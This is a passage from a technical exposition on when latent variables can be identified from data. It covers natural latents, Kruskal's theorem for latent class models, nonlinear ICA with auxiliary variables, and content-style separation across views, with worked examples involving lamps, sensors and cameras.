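Alice's own latent must also mediate. A constant satisfies the guarantee, since it is a function of every latent that Bob could use, but it carries no information. A variable that records only whether the gas is hotter than 20 °C also satisfies the guarantee, but it leaves out the rest of the information about temperature. The latents that every mediator determines are exactly the redunds. The theorem shows that every mediator determines every redund. Conversely, Bob could use X1 or X2 as his latent, so a latent that every mediator determines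 must be a function of each, which makes it a redund. The guarantee therefore ensures that Alice's latent contains only what the two parts share, and mediation ensures that it contains all of it.

### When an exact natural latent exists

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that two observables X1 and X2 have an exact natural latent if and only if they satisfy a deterministic constraint and are independent given its value. The constraint is that f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1, so either observable gives the same value. That value is itself a natural latent.

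For example, suppose two cameras are in a room whose lamp has two settings, dim and bright. The first camera shows the light level and whether the cat is in its bed. The second shows the light level and whether the door is open. The table gives the probability of each combination.

| First camera (X1) | Dim, door closed (X2) | Dim, door open (X2) | Bright, door closed (X2) | Bright, door open (X2) |
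|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim, no cat | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Dim, cat | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Bright, no cat | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Bright, cat | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The non-zero entries form two blocks, one for each light level, and the rows within each block are proportional. The door is open half the time in dim light and two-thirds of the time in bright light, whether or not the cat is in its bed. The light level is therefore a mediator. Either camera also reveals it, so it is a natural latent, with an entropy of about 0.97 bits.

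*Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) describes a general way to find the blocks, which is to link a value of X1 to a value of X2 whenever they can occur together. Each block is a set of values connected by these links. A redund must take the same value at both ends of each link, so it must be constant within each block. The largest redund is the variable that records which block the values are in. An exact natural latent has to be the largest redund, so it exists only if X1 and X2 are independent within every block.

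This can fail in two ways. The first is dependence within a block. Suppose the cat prefers its bed when the door is open, so that the four probabilities in the bright block become 0.20 and 0.10 in the upper row and 0.10 and 0.20 in the lower. The light level is still the largest redund, but it no longer mediates exactly, because the cat now provides some information about the door even when the light level is known. An exact natural latent no longer exists, but the light level is still a good approximate one, with a mediation error of about 0.05 bits.

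Second, noise can connect the blocks. *Two Classical Answers* gives the example of a fair bit X1 and a copy X2 that, with 1% probability, is replaced by a fresh coin toss. Every combination of values is now possible, so the links connect everything and the only redunds are constants. The largest redund falls from 1 bit to 0, although the mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955.

The same source relates natural latents to two older measures of what variables have in common. Péter Gács and János Körner's measure, from 1973, is the entropy of the largest redund. Aaron Wyner's, from 1975, is the least information about X1 and X2 that an exact mediator can contain. The mutual information is always at least as large as the first measure and at most as large as the second. An exact natural latent exists only when all three quantities are equal. If X2 is a copy of a fair bit X1 with a 10%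 chance of being flipped, the Gács–Körner measure is 0 bits, the mutual information is 0.531 bits and Wyner's measure is 0.873 bits. The three also differ for any two Gaussian variables whose correlation is neither zero nor perfect. An exact stochastic natural latent, a weaker kind that the observables need not determine, also requires all three to be equal.

Exact natural latents are therefore rare outside constructed examples, and Wentworth and Lorell say the interesting cases usually involve approximate ones. How good the approximation is depends on the noise. In the example with 1% noise, X1 is an exact mediator and X2 leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it, so X1 is a good approximate natural latent. With a 10% chance of a flip, X2 leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, almost half the information in X1.

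### What each theorem assumes about the other model

The formal statements show exactly how the natural latent theorem differs from an identifiability theorem in what it requires of the two models. If Θ is the restricted class, an identifiability theorem has the form

for all θ₁ and θ₂ in Θ, if p_θ₁(x) = p_θ₂(x) for all x, then θ₁ ~ θ₂.

The result for natural latents has the form

if N is natural in Alice's model, then for every model with the same distribution of X1 and X2 and a mediating latent Λ, there is a function g such that N = g(Λ).

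Alice can check the first condition by examining her own model. She does not need to know whether Bob's mixing function is smooth or linear, or whether his latents are independent. By contrast, a modeller who uses the piecewise affine theorem of Kivva and colleagues needs to know about the rival's mixing function, because the theorem does not cover curved ones.

Bob's latent must still mediate, but this requirement is weaker than it seems. If Bob predicts X2 directly from X1 without using a latent, X1 can serve as his mediator and the theorem still applies. But it then implies only that X1 determines Alice's latent, which she already knew. The guarantee is much more informative when Bob's latent is a compact summary of the data than when it is a complete copy.

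The two theorems also apply in different cases, as the light meters from the previous section show. This comparison follows from the definitions and is not a published result. The meters read X1 = Z1 + Z2 and X2 = Z2, where Z1 is the lamp's output and Z2 is the light from the window. A modeller who assumes linear mixing can recover both sources, but the meters have no exact natural latent. If the second meter reads 0.5, the first can read anything from 0.5 to 1.5. The ranges for neighbouring readings of the second meter overlap, so the links connect all the values. Therefore only a constant is a redund, and a constant does not mediate because the readings are dependent.

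In the two-camera example, by contrast, the light level is a natural latent however each camera turns it into pixels, so Alice's guarantee holds without any assumption about the mixing function. But the guarantee covers only the light level, because the cat and the door each appear in only one camera's picture, and a mediator need not contain either.

### Agreeing on the parts and the predictions

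The natural latent depends on how Alice and Bob divide the observables. In the living room example with the fixed camera, suppose the chair is always in the left half of the picture and nobody moves it during the day. If X1 and X2 are the left and right halves of one picture, they share information about the light but not about the chair. If X1 is the morning picture and X2 is the evening one, they share the chair's position, but the light may differ because people may have changed the lamp and the blind in between. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separate in space or time, but their mathematics does not require this, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one division to another.

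The size of the parts matters too. A single roll of a die gives little information about its bias, so the bias is not even approximately a redund over 1,000 separate rolls, though it is an approximate redund over two groups of 500. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observables this way because their error bounds get worse as the number of observables increases.

Alice and Bob must also make the same predictions about the parts. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that slightly different predictions can lead to very different natural latents. In its example, X1 and X2 are each a million bits long. Alice is almost certain that X2 is an exact copy of X1, and Bob is almost certain that the two are independent, but each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions is only about 50 bits in either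 direction. X1 is a natural latent for Alice with an error of about a billionth of a bit, and a constant is equally close to being natural for Bob. Alice's latent contains a million bits of information about the observables, while Bob's contains none.

The error bound doesn't apply across the two distributions because its proof uses H(R | X1) and H(R | X2) under the same distribution that makes M a mediator. Alice's latent has almost no entropy given X2 under her distribution, but nearly a million bits under Bob's. It is debatable whether the two count as similar modellers, since one expects a perfect copy and the other expects noise, and the post suggests that a small divergence may be the wrong test of closeness. Even so, the example rules out any general theorem in which a small divergence between predictions guarantees similar natural latents.

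### One latent with no preferred coordinates

Natural latents are unique only up to a one-to-one function. If N is natural and m is one-to-one, then m(N) is also natural, because each part that determines N also determines m(N), and the parts are independent given m(N) exactly when they are independent given N.

Suppose the lamp's light is yellow and the window's is blue, so either half of a picture reveals how much light comes from each source. If the halves are otherwise independent, the pair of light levels is a natural latent, and so is the pair of total brightness and the window's share of it. In identifiability theory, this kind of uniqueness is block-identifiability with a single block, and recovering the lamp's level on its own requires a further condition. One option is to use more than two parts and ask which groups of them share which information, as in a related theory called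 condensation.

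## What conditional independence recovers without redundancy

A natural latent must satisfy both mediation and redundancy, but a noisy measurement seldom determines the quantity it measures, so redundancy often fails. Latent class models, which are common in psychology and medical diagnosis, assume only mediation. The latent Z takes one of r values, called classes, and the observables are independent given the class:

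P(x1, …, xp) = Σ_i π_i P(x1 | i) ⋯ P(xp | i)

Here π_i is the probability of class i. For example, the classes might be patients with and without a disease, and the observables the results of several tests. The model is identifiable if the distribution of test results determines both how common the disease is and how often each test errs.

### Two noisy sensors

Suppose a lamp is on half the time, and several sensors each report its state correctly with probability 0.8. Their errors are independent, so the lamp's state Z is a mediator. Two sensors agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

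A rival modeller can use the first sensor, X1, as the latent. The first sensor then always matches the latent, and the second matches it with probability 0.68. Each sensor still reads "on" half the time and the two still agree 68% of the time, so the distribution of the data is the same. Many models between these two also fit, because when the latent is fair and the sensors have accuracies a and b, the distribution depends only on (2a − 1)(2b − 1), which must equal 0.36. For example, accuracies of 0.9 and 0.725 fit as well as 0.8 and 0.8.

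The model has five unknowns: the probability that the lamp is on, and each sensor's probability of reading "on" when the lamp is on and when it is off. The data provide only three independent numbers, because the probabilities of the four possible pairs of readings must sum to 1, so two unknowns are left over. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) point out in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* that a two-parameter family of solutions also remains when two classes generate two continuous observables.

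### A third sensor

With a third sensor, X1 is no longer a mediator. If X1 reads "on", the lamp is on with probability 0.8, so the other two sensors both read "on" with probability 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.52. If they were independent given X1, this probability would be 0.68² = 0.4624.

There are now seven unknowns and seven independent numbers in the data. Equal counts do not guarantee a unique solution, but in this case one can solve the equations by hand. Let π be the probability that the lamp is on, and let d_i be the difference that the lamp makes to sensor i's probability of reading "on". Let c_ij be the covariance of sensors i and j, and let t be the average product of all three sensors' deviations from their means. Independence given Z implies

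c_ij = π(1 − π) d_i d_j and t = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) d_1 d_2 d_3.

Combining these gives

t² / (c_12 c_13 c_23) = (1 − 2π)² / (π(1 − π)) and c_12 c_13 / c_23 = π(1 − π) d_1².

In the example, t is zero by symmetry, so π must be one half. Each covariance is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09, so d_1² = 0.36 and d_1 is 0.6 or −0.6. The positive root gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for reading "on", the true values. The negative root describes the same model with the two class names exchanged. The data cannot rule out this exchange, which statisticians call label swapping.

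The same reasoning applies when a researcher asks a language model to classify an item several times. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows that identifying a two-valued latent requires at least three conditionally independent judgements. To settle the labels, it assumes that the false positive and false negative rates sum to less than 1, so the language model accepts true cases more often than false ones. For the lamp sensors, the two rates sum to 0.4 with the right labels and 1.6 with the labels swapped.

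### Kruskal's condition

The general result for three observables comes from a 1977 theorem by Joseph Kruskal. Rhodes (2009) notes that Kruskal's original motivation was latent class models in psychometrics, in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*. The joint probabilities of three observables form a three-dimensional table, or tensor. In a latent class model, this table is a sum of r simpler tables, one for each class, in which every entry is a product of three numbers. Kruskal's theorem gives a condition under which there is only one way to write the table as such a sum.

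To state the condition, make a matrix for each observable, with one row per class that contains the observable's distribution in that class. The matrix's Kruskal rank is the largest number k such that every set of k rows is linearly independent. If all classes have positive probability and the three Kruskal ranks satisfy

k_1 + k_2 + k_3 ≥ 2r + 2,

then the data determine the class probabilities and all three matrices, up to label swapping. Each lamp sensor has the rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), so its Kruskal rank is 2, and the total of 6 just meets the requirement for two classes. If the third sensor were broken and gave random readings, its two rows would be identical and its Kruskal rank would be 1. The total would then be 5, and the modeller would be back to two useful sensors.

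A calculation with the sensors shows why the third observable helps. Make one table of the joint probabilities of X1 and X2 when X3 reads "on", and another for when it reads "off":

T_on = [0.26, 0.08; 0.08, 0.08] and T_off = [0.08, 0.08; 0.08, 0.26]

Semicolons separate the rows, and "on" comes before "off". Both tables combine the same class distributions, but the "on" table gives the lamp-on class four times as much weight as the "off" table does, and the lamp-off class a quarter as much. The matrix T_on T_off⁻¹ therefore multiplies each class's distribution for X1 by 4 or 1/4. These distributions are its eigenvectors, and computing them gives (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). Kivva and colleagues used the same technique to separate latents whose variances differ between two clusters. With only two sensors there is a single table, which can be factorised in many ways.

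Kruskal's condition is sufficient but, as Rhodes notes, not necessary in general. It is still tight, since *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) cites cases that miss the inequality by one and have more than one decomposition. For any number of observables, the condition becomes Σ(k_j − 1) ≥ 2r − 1. A binary observable adds at most 1 to this sum, so meeting the condition with binary observables takes at least 2r − 1 of them. Tahmasebi, Motahari and Maddah-Ali (2018), in *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures*, prove that 2r − 1 observables with any finite number of values are enough if every value has a different probability in each class. They also construct unidentifiable models with fewer observables.

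Most models need far fewer observables than this worst case. Allman and colleagues group the observables into three blocks and treat each block as a single observable with many values. They show that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 binary observables identify the model for all parameter values except a set of measure zero. For eight classes, this requires seven observables instead of fifteen. The exceptions can still matter in practice. Tahmasebi and colleagues give the example of population genetics, where the model falls in the exceptional set because many observables have exactly the same distribution in several subpopulations.

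In these larger models, the data may not determine the unknowns even when it contains more independent numbers than there are unknowns. Allman and colleagues describe a case from the statistician Leo Goodman with three classes and four binary observables. The model has 14 unknowns and the data contains 15 independent numbers, but the distributions the model can produce form a family of only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many settings of the unknowns give the same data.

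The observables can also be continuous and have distributions of any shape. Allman and colleagues prove that three observables are enough for any known number of classes if, for each observable, no class's distribution is a weighted sum (possibly with negative weights) of the others'. Their only other assumption about how the latent produces the observables is conditional independence, so the theorem doesn't require a smooth or invertible mixing function.

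### The number of classes

These theorems compare only models with the same known number of classes, which Allman and colleagues call crucial to their method. The three sensors show why this restriction matters, because a modeller who allows four classes can use the pair (X1, X2) as the latent. Given this pair, the first two readings are fixed and only the third can vary, so all three are trivially independent. The four-class model fits the data perfectly, but its latent leaves an average of 0.54 bits of uncertainty about whether the lamp is on.

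The data rule out a single class, because the readings would then be independent. A modeller who prefers the fewest classes would therefore choose two and find the lamp, but this preference is an extra assumption. *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models* (2025) proves that the data also determine the number of latents if the rival models all belong to a restricted family of models with several discrete latents.

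Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, study models in which the latent can have almost any distribution. A person's continuous traits, such as abilities, influence the answers to p yes-or-no questions through a known response function. For any finite p, almost every setting of the parameters has other settings that give exactly the same data. Fixing any finite number of the latent distribution's moments, such as its mean and variance, does not remove the ambiguity. But under some regularity conditions, the largest difference between equivalent settings is at most a constant times exp(−c(log p)²), for some c > 0. This bound shrinks faster than any power of 1/p, so with many questions the remaining ambiguity may be too small to matter.

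### Identifying the model without recovering the value

Identifying the model does not reveal whether the lamp is on at a given moment, even when the number of classes is known. Moran and Aragam distinguish recovering the latent's value for each sample from recovering only its distribution. With three sensors and unlimited data, we can learn that the lamp is on half the time and that each sensor is 80% accurate, but any reading may still be wrong.

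The entropy of the lamp's state is 1 bit. One sensor's reading leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it, and all three readings together leave 0.41 bits on average. Readings from more days improve the estimates of the sensors' accuracy but do not reduce this uncertainty, because the lamp's state on one day gives no information about its state on another.

The gap also affects agreement between modellers. Suppose Alice and Bob have both found the correct two-class model and use the same labels. Each independently samples the latent from its distribution given the three readings. When all three sensors agree, which happens 52% of the time, each modeller draws the class they indicate with probability 64/65, and the two draws match about 97% of the time. When the sensors split two to one, each modeller draws the majority class with probability 0.8, and the draws match only 68% of the time. Overall,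 they match about 83% of the time, and knowing Bob's latent leaves 0.66 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. These figures, like those for batches below, are calculated directly from the definitions and are not published results.

Alice's and Bob's latents are both mediators and have the same joint distribution with the readings. The two latents could match perfectly, for instance if both modellers could see the lamp, but they could also differ. The readings are consistent with either case, so Alice cannot guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's. The theorem that a mediator determines every redund does not apply to her latent, because it is not a redund.

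### Batches of readings

Redundancy improves if the lamp stays in one state while each sensor takes m readings with independent errors. Each observable is now a batch of readings. The lamp's state still mediates exactly between the batches, so the mediation error d is zero. The redundancy error e is the uncertainty that one batch leaves about the lamp. The previous section's error bound, d + 2e, then limits how much uncertainty any mediator can leave about the lamp. The last column of the table shows how often Alice's and Bob's independent draws differ when both use all three batches.

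| Readings per batch | Uncertainty left by one batch, e (bits) | Bound for any mediator, 2e (bits) | Draws that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.44 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.13 | 0.02% |
| 20 | 0.0056 | 0.011 | less than 0.001% |

With one reading per batch, the bound is useless because the lamp's state has only 1 bit of entropy. With ten readings, any mediator determines the state to within 0.13 bits, and with twenty, the state is very nearly a natural latent. In the long run, each additional reading reduces e by about a fifth. But e never reaches zero, because every sequence of readings is possible in either state, so the lamp's state is never an exact natural latent.

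Batches also remove the need to know the number of classes. A modeller can still use the first two observables together as a latent, but with ten readings in each, this latent leaves 0.0056 bits of uncertainty about the lamp, down from 0.54 bits with one reading in each. The bound applies to mediators with any number of values, including rivals with more classes, which Kruskal's theorem does not cover.

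More readings help only if they provide new information about the same value. If the lamp changes between readings, a longer batch mixes readings of different states. A sensor blocked by furniture for the whole batch may make the same error every time, so a thousand readings from it could be no better than one.

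## Auxiliary variables that change the latents' distribution

Batches of readings help when a latent keeps the same value throughout a batch. Nonlinear independent component analysis can instead use latents that vary, if the data include an auxiliary variable U that affects their distribution. U might be a time segment, a class label or the sound that accompanies a picture.

Suppose each living-room picture comes with a label U for the type of day: weekday, weekend or holiday. People may adjust the lamp and the blind more on some days than on others, so the latents' distribution depends on U. The theory makes two main assumptions. The latents are independent given U, so that

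p(z | u) = p1(z1 | u) ⋯ pn(zn | u),

and the mixing function f is the same for every value of U, so a given combination of settings produces the same picture on any day. Moving the camera at weekends would violate this.

The latents need not be independent overall. If people adjust both the lamp and the blind more at weekends, an unusual lamp setting suggests that it is a weekend, which makes an unusual blind setting more likely.

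Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, warn that U should not simply be a function of X. Suppose a light meter reads X1 = Z1 + Z2 and the modeller sets U = X1. Then Z1 = U − Z2, so each source determines the other once U is known. If a function of X could serve as U, X alone would identify the sources, which Darmois's construction rules out.

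### How the mixing function cancels

Let g be the inverse of f, so that z = g(x). The density of the data given U is

log p(x | u) = Σ log p_i(g_i(x) | u) + log |det J(x)|,

where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of g, known as its Jacobian. The last term measures how much g stretches or compresses space near x. It is unknown and may be very complicated, but it does not depend on u. Subtracting the equation for one value of U from the equation for another therefore removes it:

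log p(x | u1) − log p(x | u0) = Σ [log p_i(z_i | u1) − log p_i(z_i | u0)].

The left side is the logarithm of how many times more common a picture is on one type of day than on another, so it depends only on the data. The right side is a sum with one term for each latent. For any other model that fits the data, the sum over its own latents must equal the same quantity.

For example, let the lamp Z1 and the blind Z2 be Gaussian with mean zero. Both have variance 1 on weekdays. At weekends the lamp still has variance 1, but the blind has variance 4. The logarithm of the weekend-to-weekday ratio is then

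(3/8) z2² − log 2.

Pictures with the blind at its average setting are half as common at weekends as on weekdays, and those with z2 = 3 are about 15 times as common. We can therefore use this ratio to work out how far the blind is from its average setting in any picture, without knowing f.

The 45-degree rotation, W1 = (Z1 − Z2)/√2 and W2 = (Z1 + Z2)/√2, still gives independent latents on weekdays. At weekends their covariance is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, which rules out the rotation, as it did for the day and night clusters. The log ratio also rules it out. In the new coordinates, (3/8) z2² becomes (3/16)(w1² − 2w1w2 + w2²), which is not a function of w1 plus a function of w2 because it contains the product w1w2.

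### How many values of U are enough

Hyvärinen and colleagues turn this observation into a general proof. With two latents, suppose that a rival model has latents W1 and W2, and write z1 and z2 as functions of w1 and w2. Let D_i(z_i) be latent i's term in the log ratio. Since the rival must also express the ratio as a sum, the mixed second derivative with respect to w1 and w2 is zero:

D1″ a1 + D2″ a2 + D1′ b1 + D2′ b2 = 0,

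where a_i = (∂z_i/∂w1)(∂z_i/∂w2) and b_i = ∂²z_i/∂w1∂w2.

The four unknowns a1, a2, b1 and b2 describe how the rival's latents relate to the true ones and do not depend on U, so each further value of U gives another equation in the same unknowns. Four linearly independent equations force all the unknowns to be zero. If a1 is zero, then at each point z1 changes with only one of w1 and w2, and because the map is smooth and invertible, it must be the same one everywhere. The same holds for z2.

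With n latents, there are 2n unknowns for each pair of rival latents, so the theorem requires 2n + 1 values of U, or five when n = 2. The variability assumption is that the 2n resulting equations are linearly independent at every point, which means U must change the latents' distributions strongly enough and in sufficiently different ways. Under this assumption, the theorem gives component-wise identifiability.

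The variability assumption cannot hold when U changes only the variances of Gaussian latents, however many values it has. D_i is then always a multiple of z_i² plus a constant, so D_i′ and D_i″ change in fixed proportion and cannot provide separate equations. A related theorem covers such cases. It assumes that each latent's density belongs to an exponential family,

p_i(z_i | u) ∝ Q_i(z_i) exp[Σ_j T_ij(z_i) λ_ij(u)],

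with k functions T_ij for each latent. U affects only the parameters λ_ij. For a Gaussian whose variance σ² changes, k = 1, T = z² and λ = −1/(2σ²).

This theorem requires nk + 1 values of U. One of them serves as a baseline, and the differences of the λ_ij from the baseline must form an invertible matrix. The log ratios are then known linear combinations of the T_ij in each model, and inverting the matrix gives

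T(z) = A T̃(w) + c,

where T and T̃ collect the functions in the two models. The data therefore determine the functions up to a linear map A and a shift c. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that, under further smoothness conditions, A cannot mix different latents if k is at least 2, or if k = 1 and each T_i both rises and falls, as z² does.

| How U changes the latents | Sufficient number of values of U | What remains open |
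|---|---|---|
| General densities that meet the variability assumption | 2n + 1 | Order and an invertible function of each latent |
| Exponential family with k functions per latent | nk + 1 | An invertible linear map of all nk functions |
| Exponential family with k ≥ 2, or with k = 1 and a function that is not monotonic | nk + 1 | Order and an invertible function of each latent |
| Gaussians of which only the means change | n + 1 | A linear map of the latents, which may be a rotation |

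The last row remains an exception however many values U takes. If two latents have variance 1 and their means depend on U, rotating them gives two independent latents with variance 1 and different means, so the rotation is valid on every type of day.

For the lamp and the blind, nk + 1 is three. Suppose that on holidays the lamp has variance 4 and the blind has variance 1. The holiday-to-weekday log ratio is then (3/8) z1² − log 2, so the two ratios together determine how far each latent is from its average. If the holiday variances were instead 1 and 9, this ratio would also depend only on z2, so the matrix would not be invertible even though U would still have three values.

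### Rivals that survive two values of U

A single comparison gives one equation, which is usually not enough to exclude every nonlinear rival. For example, let Z1 and Z2 be the amounts of light from the lamp and the window, with independent exponential distributions. Both have mean 1 on weekdays and mean 2 at weekends. The log ratio of the weekend density to the weekday density is (z1 + z2)/2 − log 4, which depends only on total brightness.

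By a standard property of exponential distributions, the total Z1 + Z2 is independent of the window's share Z2/(Z1 + Z2) on both types of day. The total and the share therefore form a valid rival, and each depends on both sources. More types of day would not exclude this rival if the two means always changed together. A holiday with means 1 and 3 would exclude it, because a bright room would then usually get most of its light from the window, so the share would depend on the total.

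In the Gaussian example with only the lamp and the blind, weekdays and weekends are enough to identify the latents, provided that f and its inverse are smooth. The gradient of the log ratio is zero everywhere on the line z2 = 0 and nowhere else. A function of w1 plus a function of w2 can have such a line only if one of the two functions is constant. The rival latent in the other function must then depend on the blind alone, and independence forces the remaining rival latent to depend on the lamp alone. This argument is derived from the definitions and is not a published result. It illustrates that the numbers in the table are sufficient but not always necessary.

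The latents are no longer identifiable if the chair's position also varies, with variance 1 on both weekdays and weekends. The lamp and the chair are then two standard normal variables that U does not affect. A rival representation can rotate them by an angle that depends smoothly on the blind's setting. Its three latents are independent on both types of day, but two of them are nonlinear mixtures of the original latents.

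### Learning by predicting U

The density ratios also suggest a practical method. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, divide a time series into segments and train a neural network to predict which segment each data point came from. If the segments have equal length, an ideal classifier's log odds between two segments equal the log ratio of their densities. The task therefore trains the network to approximate this log ratio, in which the mixing function cancels out.

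The main theorem of time-contrastive learning assumes that a single function T, such as −z²/2 or −|z|, describes how every source's distribution changes across segments. If these distributions vary independently enough, the network's last hidden layer contains the values T(z_i) up to a linear map. Linear independent component analysis can then separate them, because T(z_i) has an upper limit and so cannot be Gaussian.

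Squaring a latent loses its sign, but the modeller can restore the sign because f is invertible. The points where z_i = 0 divide the data space in two, and the modeller can call one side positive and the other negative. Hyvärinen and Morioka acknowledge that this may be very difficult in practice.

In simulations with 20 sources, time-contrastive learning recovered T(z_i) reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures, while the comparison methods failed. It did better with more segments and worse with more layers in the mixing network. When trained on recordings of magnetic brain activity from nine resting volunteers, it learned features that later distinguished visual, auditory and tactile stimulation from rest more accurately than features from other methods did. Since nobody knows the true sources of these signals, this is evidence that the features are useful but not that they are the true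 latents.

The 2019 method of Hyvärinen and colleagues trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs with shuffled values of u. This removes the need to divide the data into segments and allows U to be a continuous variable, such as time. In simulations, the method performed similarly to time-contrastive learning.

Khemakhem and colleagues built the same idea into their identifiable variational autoencoder, which learns the mixing function together with a distribution of the latents that depends on U. The model can therefore generate new data as well as recover latents. It also allows noise, X = f(Z) + ε, if ε is independent of Z and has a known distribution. Adding independent noise multiplies the Fourier transform of the data's density by a fixed function. If that function is almost never zero, one can divide it out, so two models with the same distribution of noisy data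 must also have the same distribution of noiseless data.

On simulated data with five latents and 40 segments of 1,000 points, the learned latents had a mean correlation above 95% with the true ones. Three autoencoders that did not use U failed to recover them. In another simulation, Khemakhem and colleagues made one observable so informative about the segment that a classifier could do well without separating the latents. Time-contrastive learning then failed to recover them, but the identifiable autoencoder succeeded. A classifier can be accurate without learning the density ratios precisely, so the failure is consistent with the 2016 theorem, which assumes infinite data and an ideal classifier.

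The autoencoder's guarantee also assumes infinite data, successful optimisation and an encoder flexible enough to represent the true distribution of Z given X and U. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed that their identifiability theorem extended to discrete observables, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their simulations still suggest that identifiability is possible in that case.

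### Mediation without redundancy

This restatement in terms of mediation and redundancy is an inference from the definitions, not a published result. Z mediates between X and U, because U affects the picture only through the latents. Without noise, Z is a function of X. But Z is not a function of U, because knowing that it is a weekend does not reveal the lamp's setting. Z is therefore not a redund over X and U.

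In the Gaussian example, X and U have no exact natural latent. Every picture can occur on both weekdays and weekends, so any variable that both X and U determine must have the same value on both, which makes it a constant. A constant does not mediate between X and U, because the distribution of pictures depends on the type of day. If the two types are equally common, a picture provides only about 0.13 bits of information about U. A constant is therefore a natural latent with an error of about 0.13 bits, but it carries no information about the room. The auxiliary-variable theorems can still recover the lamp and the blind, even though X and U share so little information, because they rely on changes in distribution.

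Mediation explains part of how auxiliary variables work. Many functions of X mediate between X and U, including X itself and every invertible transformation of Z. The smallest is the list of log density ratios, which contains everything X reveals about U. In the weekday and weekend example, this list is equivalent to the distance of the blind from its average setting. Adding holidays with variances 4 and 1 makes the list equivalent to the distances of both the lamp and the blind from their average settings. Mediation identifies this pair only jointly, and independence given U then separates the two distances.

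As with the lamp sensors, large batches would restore redundancy, but only for U, which would become an approximate natural latent. U is already in the data and is not the latent the modeller wants to recover.

### Environments with their own parameters

Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, describe auxiliary variables in terms of exchangeable data. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it does not change its joint probability. By a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone first drew a parameter θ at random and then drew every observation independently from the same distribution:

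P(x¹, …, xᵐ) = ∫ p(x¹ | θ) ⋯ p(xᵐ | θ) p(θ) dθ

For example, θ might give the variances of a household's lamp and blind settings and differ between households. Pictures from one household are independent given θ. If θ had only one possible value, all the pictures would be independent draws from a single distribution, and the matrix of parameter differences would be zero. Reizinger and colleagues conclude that time-contrastive learning works because θ varies between environments.

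Reizinger and colleagues also prove that a changing mixing function can have the same effect as changing latents. In the Gaussian example, the blind could have variance 1 every day if its effect doubled at weekends. The pictures would still have the same distribution, so we couldn't tell from them whether people moved the blind more or each movement had a larger effect. They compare the two cases to scanning patients with different conditions and examining one patient with several diagnostic methods. But the equivalence holds only if the change acts on each latent separately before a fixed function mixes them, and two diagnostic methods may differ in more complicated ways.

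θ is an approximate natural latent over two large halves of a household's picture collection, just as a die's bias is over two large groups of rolls. Two modellers who make the same predictions about the halves can therefore agree on how much the household adjusts its lamp. But to identify the lamp's setting in any one picture, a modeller needs several households with sufficiently different values of θ.

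It is unclear how different the latents' distributions must be in practice. Reizinger and colleagues note that two invertible matrices can differ greatly in numerical stability. If the lamp's variance changed from 1 to 1.01 while the blind's changed from 1 to 4, the variability condition could hold exactly, but a modeller would need very many pictures to detect the change in the lamp's variance.

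### Time series without an observed U

The theorems so far assume that the modeller observes U. In *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA*, Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues (2021) point out that this may mean knowing when a hidden process switched states. They remove this requirement by using dependence over time or space. Each latent is a process independent of the others, and its value at one moment carries information about its value at another. The previous picture can then serve as U.

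Some forms of this dependence are too simple to identify the latents. Suppose the lamp and the blind are independent Gaussian time series with the same variance and the same correlation between successive values. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees at every moment gives two new series that are also independent of each other and have the same correlations over time, so both pairs fit the data equally well. Hälvä and colleagues therefore require that at most one latent has this nearly Gaussian kind of dependence. Under this and other technical conditions, they recover the latents up to their order and an invertible function of each one.

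They also allow noise with an unknown distribution, whereas Khemakhem and colleagues assume the modeller knows it. The noise must be independent from one moment to the next, so any dependence between successive observations comes from the latents. This independence, together with further conditions, including that the noiseless signal contains no independent Gaussian part, is enough to separate the signal's distribution from the noise's.

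Successive pictures may also restore redundancy. If the chair stays in place from one picture to the next, each picture determines its position, so the two pictures are two views of the same latent.

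## Several views that share some of their latents

### Two pictures of the same room

In the earlier example of a morning and an evening picture, the chair stays in place all day, but people may change the lamp and the blind. The chair's position is content, a latent that both views share. The lamp and blind settings are style, because their values can differ between the views.

Write C for the content, and S1 and S2 for the style in each view. The model is

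X1 = f1(C, S1) and X2 = f2(C, S2),

where both mixing functions are invertible. For a fixed camera, f1 and f2 are the same function f.

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves that pairs of views like these identify the content as a block. The motivation was a common way of training networks on unlabelled pictures. A computer makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and the network learns to give both copies the same encoding. The alterations are meant to change the style but not the content.

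The theorem has three main assumptions:

- f is smooth and has a smooth inverse.
- The joint density of the latents is smooth and is positive almost everywhere.
- Every style latent has some chance of changing between the views, alone or together with others, and its new value can be anywhere in some small region around the old one.

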